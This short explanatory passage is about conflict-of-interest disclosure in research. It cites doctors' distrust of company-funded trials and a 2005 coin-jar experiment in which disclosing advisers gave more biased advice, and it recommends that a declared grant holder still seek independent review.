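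Disclosing a funder can make readers trust a study less, since Kesselheim's doctors marked down even the best company trials. Hiding the funder would probably damage trust more if a critic revealed it later. Disclosure can also make the person who discloses less careful. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict gave more inflated advice than those who did not, and the estimators failed to discount it enough. A researcher who has declared a grant should therefore still ask someone with different funding to check the work.
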